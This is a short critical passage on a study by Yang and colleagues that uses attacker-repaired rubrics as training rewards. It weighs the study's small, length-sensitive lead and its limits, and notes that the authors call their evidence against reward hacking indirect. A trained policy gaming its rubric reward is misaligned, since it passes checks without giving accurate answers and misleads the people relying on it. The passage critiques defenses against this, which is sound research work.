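Its lead over the best competing method is at most 1.5 points here, and the paper gives no error margins for it. For Qwen2.5-7B, rubrics from Chasing the Tail won slightly more comparisons without the correction for length but fewer with it, which suggests that some of their advantage came from longer answers.

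Yang and colleagues acknowledge that every rubric takes several rounds of model calls and that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. The same model serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so if it is wrong about a medical fact, the error would survive every round. The repairs cover only the faults that the attacker finds, and a policy that samples thousands of answers during training may find others. Yang and colleagues call their results indirect evidence against reward hacking. They did not count false statements in the trained policies' answers, so it is unknown whether repaired rubrics would have prevented the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found.
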